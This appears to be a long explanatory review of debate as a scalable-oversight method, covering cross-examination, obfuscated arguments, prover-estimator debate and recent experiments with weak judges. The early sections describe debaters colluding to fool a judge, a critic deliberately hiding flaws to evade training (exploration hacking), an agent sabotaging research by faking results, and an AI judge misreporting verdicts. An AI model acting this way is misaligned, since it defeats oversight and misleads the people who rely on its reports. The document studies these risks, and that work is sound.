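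Well-meant changes to the rules can remove the protection that debate gives the judge. *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* (2020) gives the example of a debater who notices a flaw in the other's argument that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% risk of confusing the judge. The debater should point it out if confusion counts as a draw, but does better to say nothing if confusion makes both debaters lose. Rewarding both debaters for honesty has a similar problem, because they could agree on the same lie and the judge might not notice.

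Opposed rewards don't guarantee opposed aims, either. A commenter on that post imagines a judge that rewards the winner by pressing a button. One debater might come to value the button press, and the other the electrical signal it sends. These always occur together in training, but the debaters could later cooperate to get the judge to separate the press from the signal. Identical copies would probably value the same thing, which removes this risk, but they would also be more likely to share an aim unrelated to winning.

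Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try as hard as they can to win. Their approach starts with models that aren't misaligned enough to collude and relies on training to keep them that way. Adding debate once models are already misaligned offers much weaker protection, because they could easily collude to fool the judge.

More training might not correct such models, because it can only reinforce what a model does. Suppose a kind of flaw comes up in 10,000 debates. If the critic mentions it once in every thousand, training can reward about ten examples and make the behaviour more common. If the critic would mention it only once in a billion, there will almost certainly be no examples to reward. Deliberately avoiding well-rewarded behaviour so that training won't reinforce it is called exploration hacking.

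### Guarantees that training explores enough

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) try to address this in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an isolated data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper. The developer then resets the data centre.

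The developer would have to show that training has taught the agent to debate about as well as possible, and that debating well means giving mostly correct answers. It would also have to show that the error rate stays low once the agent is in use, which the sketch tries to ensure by continuing the training, and that the remaining errors can't add up to serious harm. For instance, an agent that took 1,000 actions with a 1% error rate might take ten harmful ones, so the argument would work only if successful sabotage required clearly more than ten.

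Collusion between the models would undermine the claim that the agent debates as well as it can. Buhl and colleagues address this with an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that no untried strategy would earn the models much more reward. If a critic were hiding flaws, it would earn more by pointing them out, so a sound guarantee would rule out such collusion. The developer wouldn't need to infer the model's intentions or decide what counts as collusion.

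They suggest several ways to get such evidence. A developer could train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring, or estimate it from the best of many attempts by a trusted model. The developer could also train the critic further while keeping the proposer fixed. If the proposer's reward hardly fell, that would suggest the earlier training hadn't missed much. But a critic that was still deliberately hiding flaws would produce the same result, so this test isn't enough on its own.

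Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees, and they expect to need new methods that examine a model's internal workings. They describe their overall argument as "not strong with current techniques".

In the sketch, the judge is an AI model standing in for a human, so it could collude too, by deliberately misreporting what a person would decide. Buhl suggests that this model could be much less capable than the debaters, perhaps too weak to manipulate its own training. But giving a false verdict takes much less skill, so the developer would still have to test the judge on claims already known to be true or false.

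## Does cross-examination stop a model from evading its opponent?

Cross-examination should make it much harder for a model to evade an objection by changing what it says it meant. One debater questions earlier copies of the other, which don't know what objection is coming, and quotes their replies to the judge. This doesn't help when neither model knows where an argument goes wrong, and researchers have proposed other rules for that case. Most of the evidence comes from mathematical proofs and debates between people.

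### What went wrong in debates between people

In 2019, Barnes and colleagues ran debates with people standing in for the models. One debater honestly defended the right answer to a physics puzzle, while the other used any means to defend a wrong one. One puzzle was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes' reading. Early free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

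Dishonest debaters often dodged questions. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest side pretended not to understand and replied with a question of its own. Judges struggled to track which objections the debaters had answered, and both debaters often just repeated their best points.

A dishonest debater could also break the problem down in a misleading way and then make only true claims about the pieces. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they spent the debate attacking this breakdown than when they presented their own. Barnes and colleagues therefore had both sides present an argument at the same time and then attack each other's. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a further fix that lets debaters dispute whether a set of claims supports the answer, even if each claim is true.

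The new rules also made the debaters pick one disputed claim in each round and argue only about it in the next. The judge decided the whole debate on the final, narrow claim. This made questions harder to dodge, but a dishonest debater could still change the meaning of a word between rounds.

### One word with two meanings

In one puzzle, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and pushes aside more water, so the water spills over. But "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together.

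| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | Would an increase make the water spill? |
|---|---|---|
| Ice alone | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Ice and air | No | Yes |

The argument fails on either meaning. But if the honest debater disputes that the displacement increases, the dishonest one can say it meant the ice alone. If the honest debater disputes that the water would spill, the dishonest one can say it meant the ice and the air. Each defence is correct by itself, and the judge looks at only one step of the argument.

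The honest debater could try to explain the switch, but it had only 250 characters for its argument, and Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations didn't work reliably. The judge couldn't penalise every vague statement either, because honest debaters make them too. Even "displacement" had several reasonable meanings in this puzzle. With less familiar ideas, a debate might not have room to define every term.

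### Questioning an earlier copy

Barnes and colleagues' solution was to let a debater question its opponent as it was earlier in the debate:

1. The questioner chooses an earlier statement by its opponent.
2. The system restores a copy of the opponent as it was just after making that statement.
3. The questioner asks the copy a question of up to 200 characters, and the copy replies at similar length.
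4. The questioner can repeat this around ten times, with a fresh copy each time, and choose one exchange to show the judge.

Because the copies can't confer and don't know which part of the argument the questioner will attack, they can't pick the meaning that suits the later dispute. The judge reads only the exchange that the questioner quotes, so the other questions take none of the judge's time.

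In the iceberg debate, the questioner could ask whether the displacement includes the air's. If the copies say it doesn't, the questioner can quote that answer and argue that the water doesn't have to spill. If they say it does, the questioner can point out that the air escapes instead of sinking lower. If the copies disagree, the questioner can quote a reply that contradicts what its opponent says now.

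The dishonest debater might refuse to choose either meaning. Barnes and colleagues hoped the questioner could then rephrase the question and, if that failed, quote the refusal as evidence of evasion. A debater that won't say whether a claim is true should also be unable to rely on it later.

They give a simpler example about prime numbers. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), but a dishonest debater claims there are five, including two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the debater has counted 5 twice. If it doesn't, the only prime in that range is 7. Under cross-examination, the debater has to choose one definition, and the honest side can then attack the resulting mistake.

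### How many questions are enough?

Suppose each copy independently gives one meaning 70% of the time and the other meaning 30% of the time. The chance that ten questions reveal both is

1 − 0.7^10 − 0.3^10 ≈ 0.97

So whichever meaning the opponent adopts later, the questioner will almost certainly have a quotation that contradicts it. Rare inconsistencies are harder to catch. If the copies give the second meaning only 5% of the time, ten questions reveal both meanings about 40% of the time, and reaching 97% takes 69 questions.

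The same calculation shows a risk for honest debaters. If an honest model misunderstands a question 5% of the time, its opponent has a 40% chance of getting at least one odd reply in ten attempts. A judge that sees only this reply can't tell an occasional slip from systematic evasion. Showing the judge all ten replies, each up to 200 characters long, would help but could add 2,000 characters to the judge's reading.

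A commenter raised a related problem with a stricter version of cross-examination, in which a debater loses if its copies disagree. The opponent could ask a question so obscure and irrelevant that two honest copies might well answer differently.

Cross-examination might also make training unstable. A dishonest debater wants to be unpredictable to its opponent, but its copies need to agree with each other. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where teammates must make the same move and can't coordinate in secret. A team with a fixed plan is predictable, but teammates who choose at random will make different moves two times out of three. The researchers think cross-examination has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change, so training might never settle.

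### From PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, cross-examination also greatly extends what a weak judge can decide. The basic debate game, in which the debaters repeatedly halve a disputed computation until one step remains, lets the judge decide problems in PSPACE.

The basic game can fail when the judge can't read a whole state of the computation. If each state takes a million bits and the judge can read only a thousand, the proposer has to summarise the halfway state. A vague summary might fit one state that follows from the start and another that leads to the claimed result, even if no single state does both. Whichever half the critic attacks, the proposer can say it meant the state that makes that half correct, which is the same trick the debater uses in the iceberg example.

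With cross-examination, the critic can ask a copy of the proposer from the start of the game about any single bit, such as bit 5,000 of the state after step 700. If the copies have a usual answer to every such question, the answers form a complete record of the computation, even though nobody has written it down. If the final result is wrong, the record contains a wrong step, and the critic can steer the debate to that step, so the judge has to read only the few bits involved in it. If the proposer changes one of those bits to hide the error, the critic can quote the copy's earlier answer.

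Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, while the judge still needs only polynomial time. A problem is in NEXP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. Such a proof can be far too long to write down, with 2^100 (about 10^30) entries, for example.

The critic can't ask about every bit of such a record, so it has to know where the error is before it asks. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that each debater knows everything the other knows, including how the other would answer any question. Barnes and colleagues justify this assumption by making the debaters copies of the same model.

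A commenter objected that two copies may know different things once they start working. For example, if they race to solve separate puzzles, each will focus on its own and learn little about the other's. The reply was that the debaters could share their internal activity as well as their weights. Irving made a similar point in 2025, saying that a debater shouldn't be able to hide things from a similar opponent that can read its thoughts or context. He didn't expect this to hold if one model was much stronger than the other or very different from it.

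### Copying people and copying models

Nobody can restore a person's earlier state of mind, so Barnes and colleagues approximated it. When an answer surprised the questioner, the debaters could go back to the statement in question, settle what it meant and replay the debate from there. This relied on good faith, because a losing debater could keep asking to go back. They also had an untested plan to give each debater a teammate who would wait outside, read the debate only up to the disputed statement and then answer the question.

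Copying a language model is easy. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* points out that a developer can run several copies of the model, or just query the same model with the later messages removed from its context. The model then cannot see what happened afterwards.

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of this procedure on debates between language models. Barnes and colleagues say it seemed to help in practice but give no success rates. In *LM vs LM*, the study of factual claims described earlier, one model questioned another, but there was no debate and no separate judge.

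Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by running the same debates with two kinds of questioning, one in which the opponent answers with the whole debate in view and one in which a restored copy answers. If cross-examination works as intended, the judge should accept fewer wrong answers when the restored copy is questioned. The researchers would also need to check how often misleading quotations made the judge reject correct answers.

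### Flaws that neither debater can find

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported a problem that cross-examination doesn't solve. A dishonest debater can make an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument with a flaw that neither side can locate. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to say which step to reject.

The same difficulty had appeared in an earlier debate about how far two pipes would squirt water. Barnes was playing both sides. As the honest debater, she was confident that without friction the water had to travel equally far from both pipes, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side argued for a different answer using Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, and she couldn't find the mistake in that argument.

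Cross-examination can reveal what a debater means or knows, but not where the flaw is if the debater doesn't know either. The copies may all give the same answers, and the honest debater still has to guess which step to attack.

If an argument has 100 steps and one contains an unknown flaw, checking one step at random finds the flaw 1% of the time. Across 100 separate debates about the same argument, each with one random check, the chance of finding it at least once is only about 63%.

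The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, since a correct argument may be just as long. Suppose an honest debater needs 100 correct steps, and its opponent says each has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the judge agrees and treats the steps as independent, it will put the chance that they are all correct at only 37%. To be 90% sure of the conclusion, the judge would have to be about 99.9% sure of each step. Whether the debater is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a long argument in which nearly every step it checks is correct.

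Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is very hard to factor. A known test can prove that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has no factors below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't reliably say which one without being able to factor the number.

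Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that kind. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss. As far as they could tell, a debater could construct hard-to-distinguish obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. An expert who had solved many similar problems might sense that an argument was suspicious but be unable to justify that to a layperson.

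They concluded that the earlier results were too optimistic because they relied on debaters having unlimited computing power. Debaters with limited power may be able to support a conclusion only if they could write out and check its entire argument, or if the conclusion would still hold with a few steps wrong.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem by requiring a complete written argument. The proposer writes down every step, the critic points to one it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the task takes T steps, an honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T. It never has to search for a flaw in something its opponent left unwritten.

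The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. For example, if a model drafted a very long contract, a person would need to read only a fixed number of its sentences. The judge can ask a copy of the proposer for a specific part of the argument instead of reading the whole transcript.

A version of the protocol can also handle arguments that involve chance, which the basic game can't. Each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1 by questioning a separate copy of its opponent. They add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If one number is truly random and independent of the other, the result is random too, so neither debater can control it.

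This also lets debaters argue about judgements that people disagree about. In one example, a model reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn predicts that three-quarters of people would say a certain study has a serious flaw. If the critic disputes this, the developer asks a sample of people, and the critic wins if the true share is far enough from three-quarters.

The guarantee for this version is weaker. The honest side wins at least 60% of the time, although repeating the debate can raise that. The argument also can't be too sensitive to small errors in people's judgements. If changing the probability of each judgement by at most ε changes the probability of the final answer by less than Kε, the number of judgements needed grows with K². Even with K = 1, the published protocol collects about 20 million samples to settle one disputed human judgement, though constants in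 proofs are often much larger than practical methods need.

The main drawback is that the proposer has to write out an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. For a large change to a program, this could mean explaining how and why every piece of the code works and answering each plausible objection in advance. Some correct conclusions may have no argument short enough to write down.

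In later theoretical work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use "cross-examination" to mean having the judge check one disputed gate in a circuit. They extend this method to the judge's own work. One debater writes out the steps by which the judge would reach its verdict, and the other points to an error in them. But this result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't help debaters find an obfuscated flaw.

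### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a protocol that doesn't require the honest side to find the flaw. A prover gives an answer and breaks it into smaller claims. An estimator assigns each claim a probability of being true. The prover picks one claim and says whether its probability is too low, too high or about right. That claim becomes the subject of the next round, and the judge rules only on the last claim.

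In the final round, the prover's reward is

reward = direction × (truth − estimate)

The direction is +1 if the prover's output was "too low", −1 if it was "too high" and 0 if it was "about right". The truth is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. If the estimator gave a true claim a probability of 0.6, the prover gains 0.4 for outputting "too low" and loses 0.4 for "too high". The estimator's reward is the negative of the prover's.

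Earlier rounds test whether the estimator is consistent. Suppose it gives the main claim a probability of 20%, but then gives the smaller claims probabilities that together imply 90% for the main claim. A prover that had said "too low" would gain 0.7 on average, before any weighting for the round. The final round also uses a form of cross-examination. A copy of the prover that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence, so the prover can't adapt the evidence to the dispute.

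To see how this deals with an obfuscated argument, suppose a prover makes 100 claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can say that the main conclusion is false and that each of the 100 claims is 99% likely to be true. If the prover picks one at random and says "too low", its average reward is

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

The prover also earns nothing on average by saying "too high". The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't improve on, whereas the critic in ordinary debate has to find the false claim.

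But an honest prover may face the same estimates. Even if all 100 claims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, the estimator can estimate as if one were false. Each estimate is then wrong by only 0.01, so the prover gains little by exposing the error. The protocol therefore gives more weight to later rounds, by an amount that depends on how fragile the argument is.

ρ (rho) measures how fragile a conclusion is. If each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρε chance of changing. A conclusion that needs all 100 of its claims has a ρ of 100. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives a ρ of 4 for a conclusion that rests on a majority of studies when two-thirds of them support it.

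### What the proof guarantees

The paper proves that an honest prover can get an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debate breaks a claim into smaller ones. The prover must know the answers to all the smaller claims and have a stable argument, meaning one with a sufficiently low ρ. With d = 3, the guaranteed reward is 1/256 if ρ is 4, but 1/100,000,000 if ρ is 100, which would be almost useless as a training signal.

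The paper proves that some estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward close to what the prover deserves for the questions it answers correctly, even if the argument is unstable. A correct but fragile argument may therefore lose, so the protocol accepts fewer wrong answers but also rejects some correct ones.

The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and the extra amount rises steeply with q, the number of claims in each round. The bound includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten. The proof therefore treats q as small and fixed. The example with 100 claims works only because its probabilities are so simple.

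The paper also doesn't provide a practical way to build the estimator. Its proof uses a procedure that requires the correct answers in advance, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that training will find one. The guarantee covers average rewards over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong in a particular debate.

The first version of the main theorem mistakenly defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of each claim given the earlier ones. Three new co-authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the overall probability of each claim instead.

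### Has this solved the obfuscation problem?

Barnes, replying to Brown-Cohen and Irving in 2025, praised their technical work but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. A judge can always avoid accepting obfuscated arguments by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The original problem was to avoid accepting them without also rejecting good arguments, and she didn't think their protocol solved the examples from 2020. She also called their paper's title a bit misleading.

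She objected mainly to the stability requirement, which rules out arguments in which errors can build up, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. The honest debaters in her physics debates often used such arguments, although she allowed that they might have found sturdier ones by drawing on more independent evidence. Irving agreed with her assessment. Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, thought the result should still significantly change the views of people who had believed that obfuscation would let dishonest debaters win.

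The corrected version still requires stability, so the objection stands. It suggests using a proof checker such as Lean for mathematical claims and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This seems sensible for mathematics, but it leaves out long arguments in other fields that depend on every step and that no program can check. Barnes hoped for a protocol that could detect when the debaters would be able to find a flaw if there were one, so that an honest debater could win with a long, fragile argument that it understood well.

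The judge's own biases are a separate problem. A commenter asked what would happen if people always rated claims with a negative tone as improbable. The prover writes the claims and chooses which one the judge sees, so it could exploit this bias, and the estimator might have no good defence. Irving called such errors "a big issue". This protocol assumes that the final judgement is sound, though others might tolerate certain kinds of systematic error.

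### Can models learn to play this game?

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models as provers and estimators on questions about long reading passages. Larger models acted as the judge. The estimator learned from the judge's labels on the smaller claims, which should have made its task easier than in the original protocol.

Neither model learned reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative or near zero, and the prover barely changed from its starting point. In a sample debate from a trained model with 3 billion parameters, the smaller claims had little to do with the original one, and the estimator's probabilities were all near 50%. Versions with 8 billion parameters did no better, though training one for just 120 steps took four days.

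Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn. Their experiment can't rule out simpler explanations, such as weak models, short debates and unreliable labels. They also didn't measure obfuscation, so the results don't show whether a capable estimator could resist it. The experiment does show that rewarding models for good estimates isn't enough if they can't yet break a claim into relevant parts.

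## When does a critic help a weaker judge?

A critic helps a weaker judge when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It probably also helps if the judge checks the criticism instead of just summarising it. In the most detailed recent experiments, a single criticism improved verdicts considerably for some pairs of models, and further argument added almost nothing. For other pairs, the critic made no measurable difference.

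### Debates about a hidden text

Some earlier experiments used judges that lacked information rather than ability. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two models a science-fiction story and had them argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story and saw only the debaters' arguments, with labels showing which quotations really came from the text.

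AI judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after consultancy and 48% with no help. Human judges were right 88%, 78% and 60% of the time in the same conditions. Judges' accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive but fell as consultants did.

The comparison with consultancy probably overstated the benefit of debate. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael pointed out that the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Since the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, the judge could be right at most 60% of the time, even if it rejected only wrong answers.

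Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) then repeated the comparison with a better-calibrated judge in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained models by having them debate copies of themselves, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training consultants to be persuasive brought no such gain. This is better evidence for debate than the earlier comparison, but the effect is small and the judge still couldn't see the text.

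### When the judge can see everything

A weak model that supervises a strong one may lack relevant information, or it may have all of it and still not understand it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both situations on nine sets of questions in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges ranged from the much weaker Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

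Debate beat consultancy throughout, but it didn't reliably beat a judge working alone. When an article was hidden from the judges, debate helped all of them except Gemma 7B, though showing them the article helped more. On maths, science and logic questions with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better without debate.

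When the model argued for the answer it believed, it was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the question type. Without an opponent, the judge was about as likely to believe the model when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent, the judge rejected many more of the wrong answers but also a few more of the right ones. An opponent can therefore help a judge accept fewer wrong answers even when it doesn't improve overall accuracy.

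### Five pairs of models

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigates why debate helps some judges and not others. The study began with five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. Some pairs worked on programming competition problems and others on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The ground truth came from hidden tests for the programming problems and from the exact target grid for the puzzles.

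The judge always saw the whole problem and the proposer's answer, and had to decide whether the answer was correct. The researchers compared four formats:

- **Answer only:** the judge sees nothing else.
- **Consultancy:** the proposer also defends its answer over several turns.
- **Answer and critique:** a second copy of the proposer's model agrees or disagrees with the answer and gives its reasons.
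- **Full debate:** the proposer and critic then respond to each other.

The table gives the judge's macro-F1, which counts errors on right and wrong answers equally. The gains are in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| Debater / judge | Task | Consultancy | Full debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.69 | 0.83 | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | 0.77 | 0.91 | +14.0 |
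| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | 0.62 | 0.77 | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.78 | 0.79 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.74 | 0.74 | −0.2 |

The first three gains are statistically significant. But the two on grid puzzles come from only about 120 puzzles each, so the true gains could be anywhere from 6 to more than 20 points. On the last two pairs, the researchers could have missed a gain of up to about 3 to 5 points.

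Most of the improvement came from accepting fewer wrong programs. The larger Qwen judge accepted about 61% of wrong programs after consultancy but 33% after debate. It rejected about 5% of correct programs in both cases.

Giving the judge more to read doesn't explain the gains. Adding a second consultant that defended its own answer, which used roughly as much compute as a debate, made no significant difference to the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse.

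In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added competition maths for three of the pairs. Debate beat consultancy on two of them, bringing the total to five gains in eight comparisons. But for one of these gains, the judge in the gpt-oss pair scored 0.75 both after a debate and when it read only the answer, so debate only avoided the harm that consultancy had done.

Maths may also be a poor test. In the first version of their post, Elasky and colleagues warned that models often reached the right final answer through nonsensical steps. A critic could then be right that the reasoning was flawed but wrong about the answer.

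### The critic must be better than the judge

In all five original pairs, the debater was better at checking answers than at producing them. It solved 60% to 74% of the problems but classified 76% to 91% of answers correctly. Since two of those pairs gained nothing from debate, this difference alone doesn't explain the gains.

Critics tended to help when they could classify answers better than the judge could by itself. The next table compares the critics' and judges' macro-F1 scores. The critics' scores are calculated from how often they agreed with right answers and with wrong ones.

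| Debater / judge | Critic alone | Judge, answer only | Judge, answer and critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

In the pairs that gained, the critique raised the judge's score almost exactly to the critic's level. The gpt-oss critic was worse than its judge, so always following the critic would have lowered the judge's accuracy.

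This also explains why a better judge benefits less. When the researchers replaced the larger Qwen judge with the 122B model that was debating, the gain over consultancy fell from 14 points to 3.3. The judge's score after a debate hardly changed, but its score after consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81.

Simpler instructions also cut the gain for the original judge, to 7.3 points. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer and work through an example itself, which seems to have led it to invent errors. In one debate, it rejected a correct program for mishandling a negative index, although the line just above prevented that. With both the better judge and the simpler instructions, the gain was 1.9 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

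### Checking the criticism or summarising it

Elasky and colleagues argue that the judge must also check a criticism rather than just summarise it. They had Claude Opus read transcripts in which the judge had reached the correct verdict and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own. The three judges that gained from debate had done some in 91% to 100% of the debates reviewed. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate was 82% after consultancy but only 31% after debate. For Qwen3-4B, it was 67% after consultancy and 53% after debate.

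In one of the successful cases, the task was to write a program that takes two numbers, n and s, and builds a tree with n points whose subtree sizes add up to s. A point's subtree is that point and everything below it. The total is smallest when every other point is directly below the root. The root's subtree then has n points and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has one, so the total is 2n − 1. The proposer's program wrongly assumed the smallest total was n. With three points, it would try to build a tree with a total of 3, although the minimum is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5.

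When the judge saw only the answer, it worked through the problem's examples and one trivial case, filled in a table of ticks and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic objected that the minimum was wrong. The judge then worked out the minimum for itself, tried n = 3 and s = 3, and rejected the program. The researchers' accounts differ on whether the critic or the judge thought of that example, but the judge clearly did more than repeat the objection.

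The gpt-oss judge failed on a simpler objection. The critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong output for n = 0, where the answer should have been 1, although it mistakenly said that the program printed 0 when it actually printed 4. The judge made a table of test cases and wrote in the row for n = 0 that the program had a special rule and printed 1, but the program had no such rule. The judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

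The judge's table looked like a check, so a developer can't confirm that a judge is checking just by asking it to show its work. The measured rates of checking are also uncertain, because they depend on one AI reviewer whose reliability no person tested, and one of the judges it reviewed was another Claude Opus model.

It is also unclear how much the checking matters. The two judges that checked less also had critics with little or no advantage over them, so either factor could explain why debate didn't help. In the June version, Elasky and colleagues suggest the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's opinion. On code, the larger Qwen judge's recall (the share of a class of answers it identified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Problems that mislead a critic are probably harder for the judge too, which may account for part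 of the gap.

### Checking only what the proposer shows

A judge can do a lot of checking and still miss an error if it accepts the proposer's description of the problem. In one grid puzzle, a consultant claimed that the answer consisted of four copies of the input, two of them flipped. The judge checked that the rows of the proposed grid matched this description and accepted the answer, which had 165 wrong cells. It never tested the description against the puzzle's examples, one of which contradicted it.

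In a debate on the same puzzle, the critic objected to the repeated copies but then dropped the point. The judge returned to it, found that the output in each of the five examples contained the input only once, and rejected the answer.

In 89% to 100% of false acceptances on the grid puzzles, the judge had adopted the proposer's rule without testing it properly. On code, judges often ran only the test cases in the transcript. Critics made the same mistake. When they endorsed a wrong answer, they had usually accepted the proposer's approach and checked only the details.

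One-sided explanations are therefore both useful and dangerous. When Gemini 3 Flash saw only the answer, it wrongly rejected correct grids in 10.8% of all cases and accepted wrong ones in 13.3%. After consultancy, wrong rejections fell to 0.8%, but false acceptances rose to 18.3%. The explanations helped the judge recognise correct rules but also made wrong rules more convincing. A critic can give the judge another view of the problem.

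### Do later rebuttals help?

Later rebuttals gave no measurable benefit beyond the critic's first message. On the three pairs that gained from debate, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. For the smaller Qwen judge, rebuttals changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection, but macro-F1 did not improve.

A full debate between the Claude models cost about $1.55 per puzzle, while a single critique and a verdict cost about $0.76. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that three rounds of debate were no better than one.

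These results give a developer little reason to include rebuttals on similar problems. They don't refute the theory that a long exchange can narrow a dispute to something a weak judge can decide, because most of these problems were short enough for one objection to identify the error, and nobody had trained the models to use later rounds well.

### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues ran non-zero-sum debates. The critic could agree with the proposer, and the instructions described a collaborative review in which both could win. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, objected that this wasn't adversarial debate and "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with some extra help.

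The researchers accepted that their debates weren't adversarial. They chose this format partly because it allows a fairer comparison with a consultant that picks its own answer. It also lets the critic be honest when it finds nothing wrong. Critics attacked a correct answer in less than 2% of cases on grid puzzles and in 3% to 11% on code.

However, we can learn little from the results about what would happen if the proposer and critic both wanted to deceive the judge. Even without that motive, the critics endorsed a wrong answer in 7% to 20% of cases. The researchers suggest training with a reward scheme that penalises both models when they agree on a wrong answer. But a judge without the ground truth might not notice that the answer is wrong.

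The same commenter worried that macro-F1 exaggerated the benefit, because it favours judges that split their verdicts more evenly between acceptance and rejection. In reply, the researchers published the gains in plain accuracy, which were smaller but all statistically significant. Accuracy rose by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pair on code and by about 11 points each for Gemini and Claude on grid puzzles.

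Another commenter pointed out that the critic and judge always came from the same model family and might share blind spots. A critic from another family might raise objections the judge would never have considered. The researchers said they planned to test this.

### Choosing the best of many arguments

Arcadia Alignment tested a more adversarial critic, which had to attack every solution and could never concede. To estimate what training would do without training the models, its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then judged whether each solution was correct. This took more than 50,000 calls to Claude per problem and cost about $500.

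They simulated pressure to win by drawing n solutions at random, with replacement, and keeping the one the judge rated highest. If N solutions are ranked from worst (1) to best (N), the chance of choosing the one with rank r is

P(r) = (r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

With 50 solutions, the top-rated one has a 2% chance of being chosen in a single draw and an 18% chance when the best of ten draws is kept. The researchers selected critiques the same way, but kept those that lowered the judge's rating most. They then measured how often the chosen solution was correct, which differs from how often the judge was right.

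Without a critic, stronger selection on programming problems raised the judge's approval while the solutions became less accurate. Adding a critic largely prevented this, and it also helped on proofs written for the proof checker Lean. On grid puzzles, selection improved accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming problems and grid puzzles but hurt on Lean proofs. Giving the proposer more thinking tokens didn't explain the gains on programming problems and grid puzzles, but it worked better than debate on Lean proofs.

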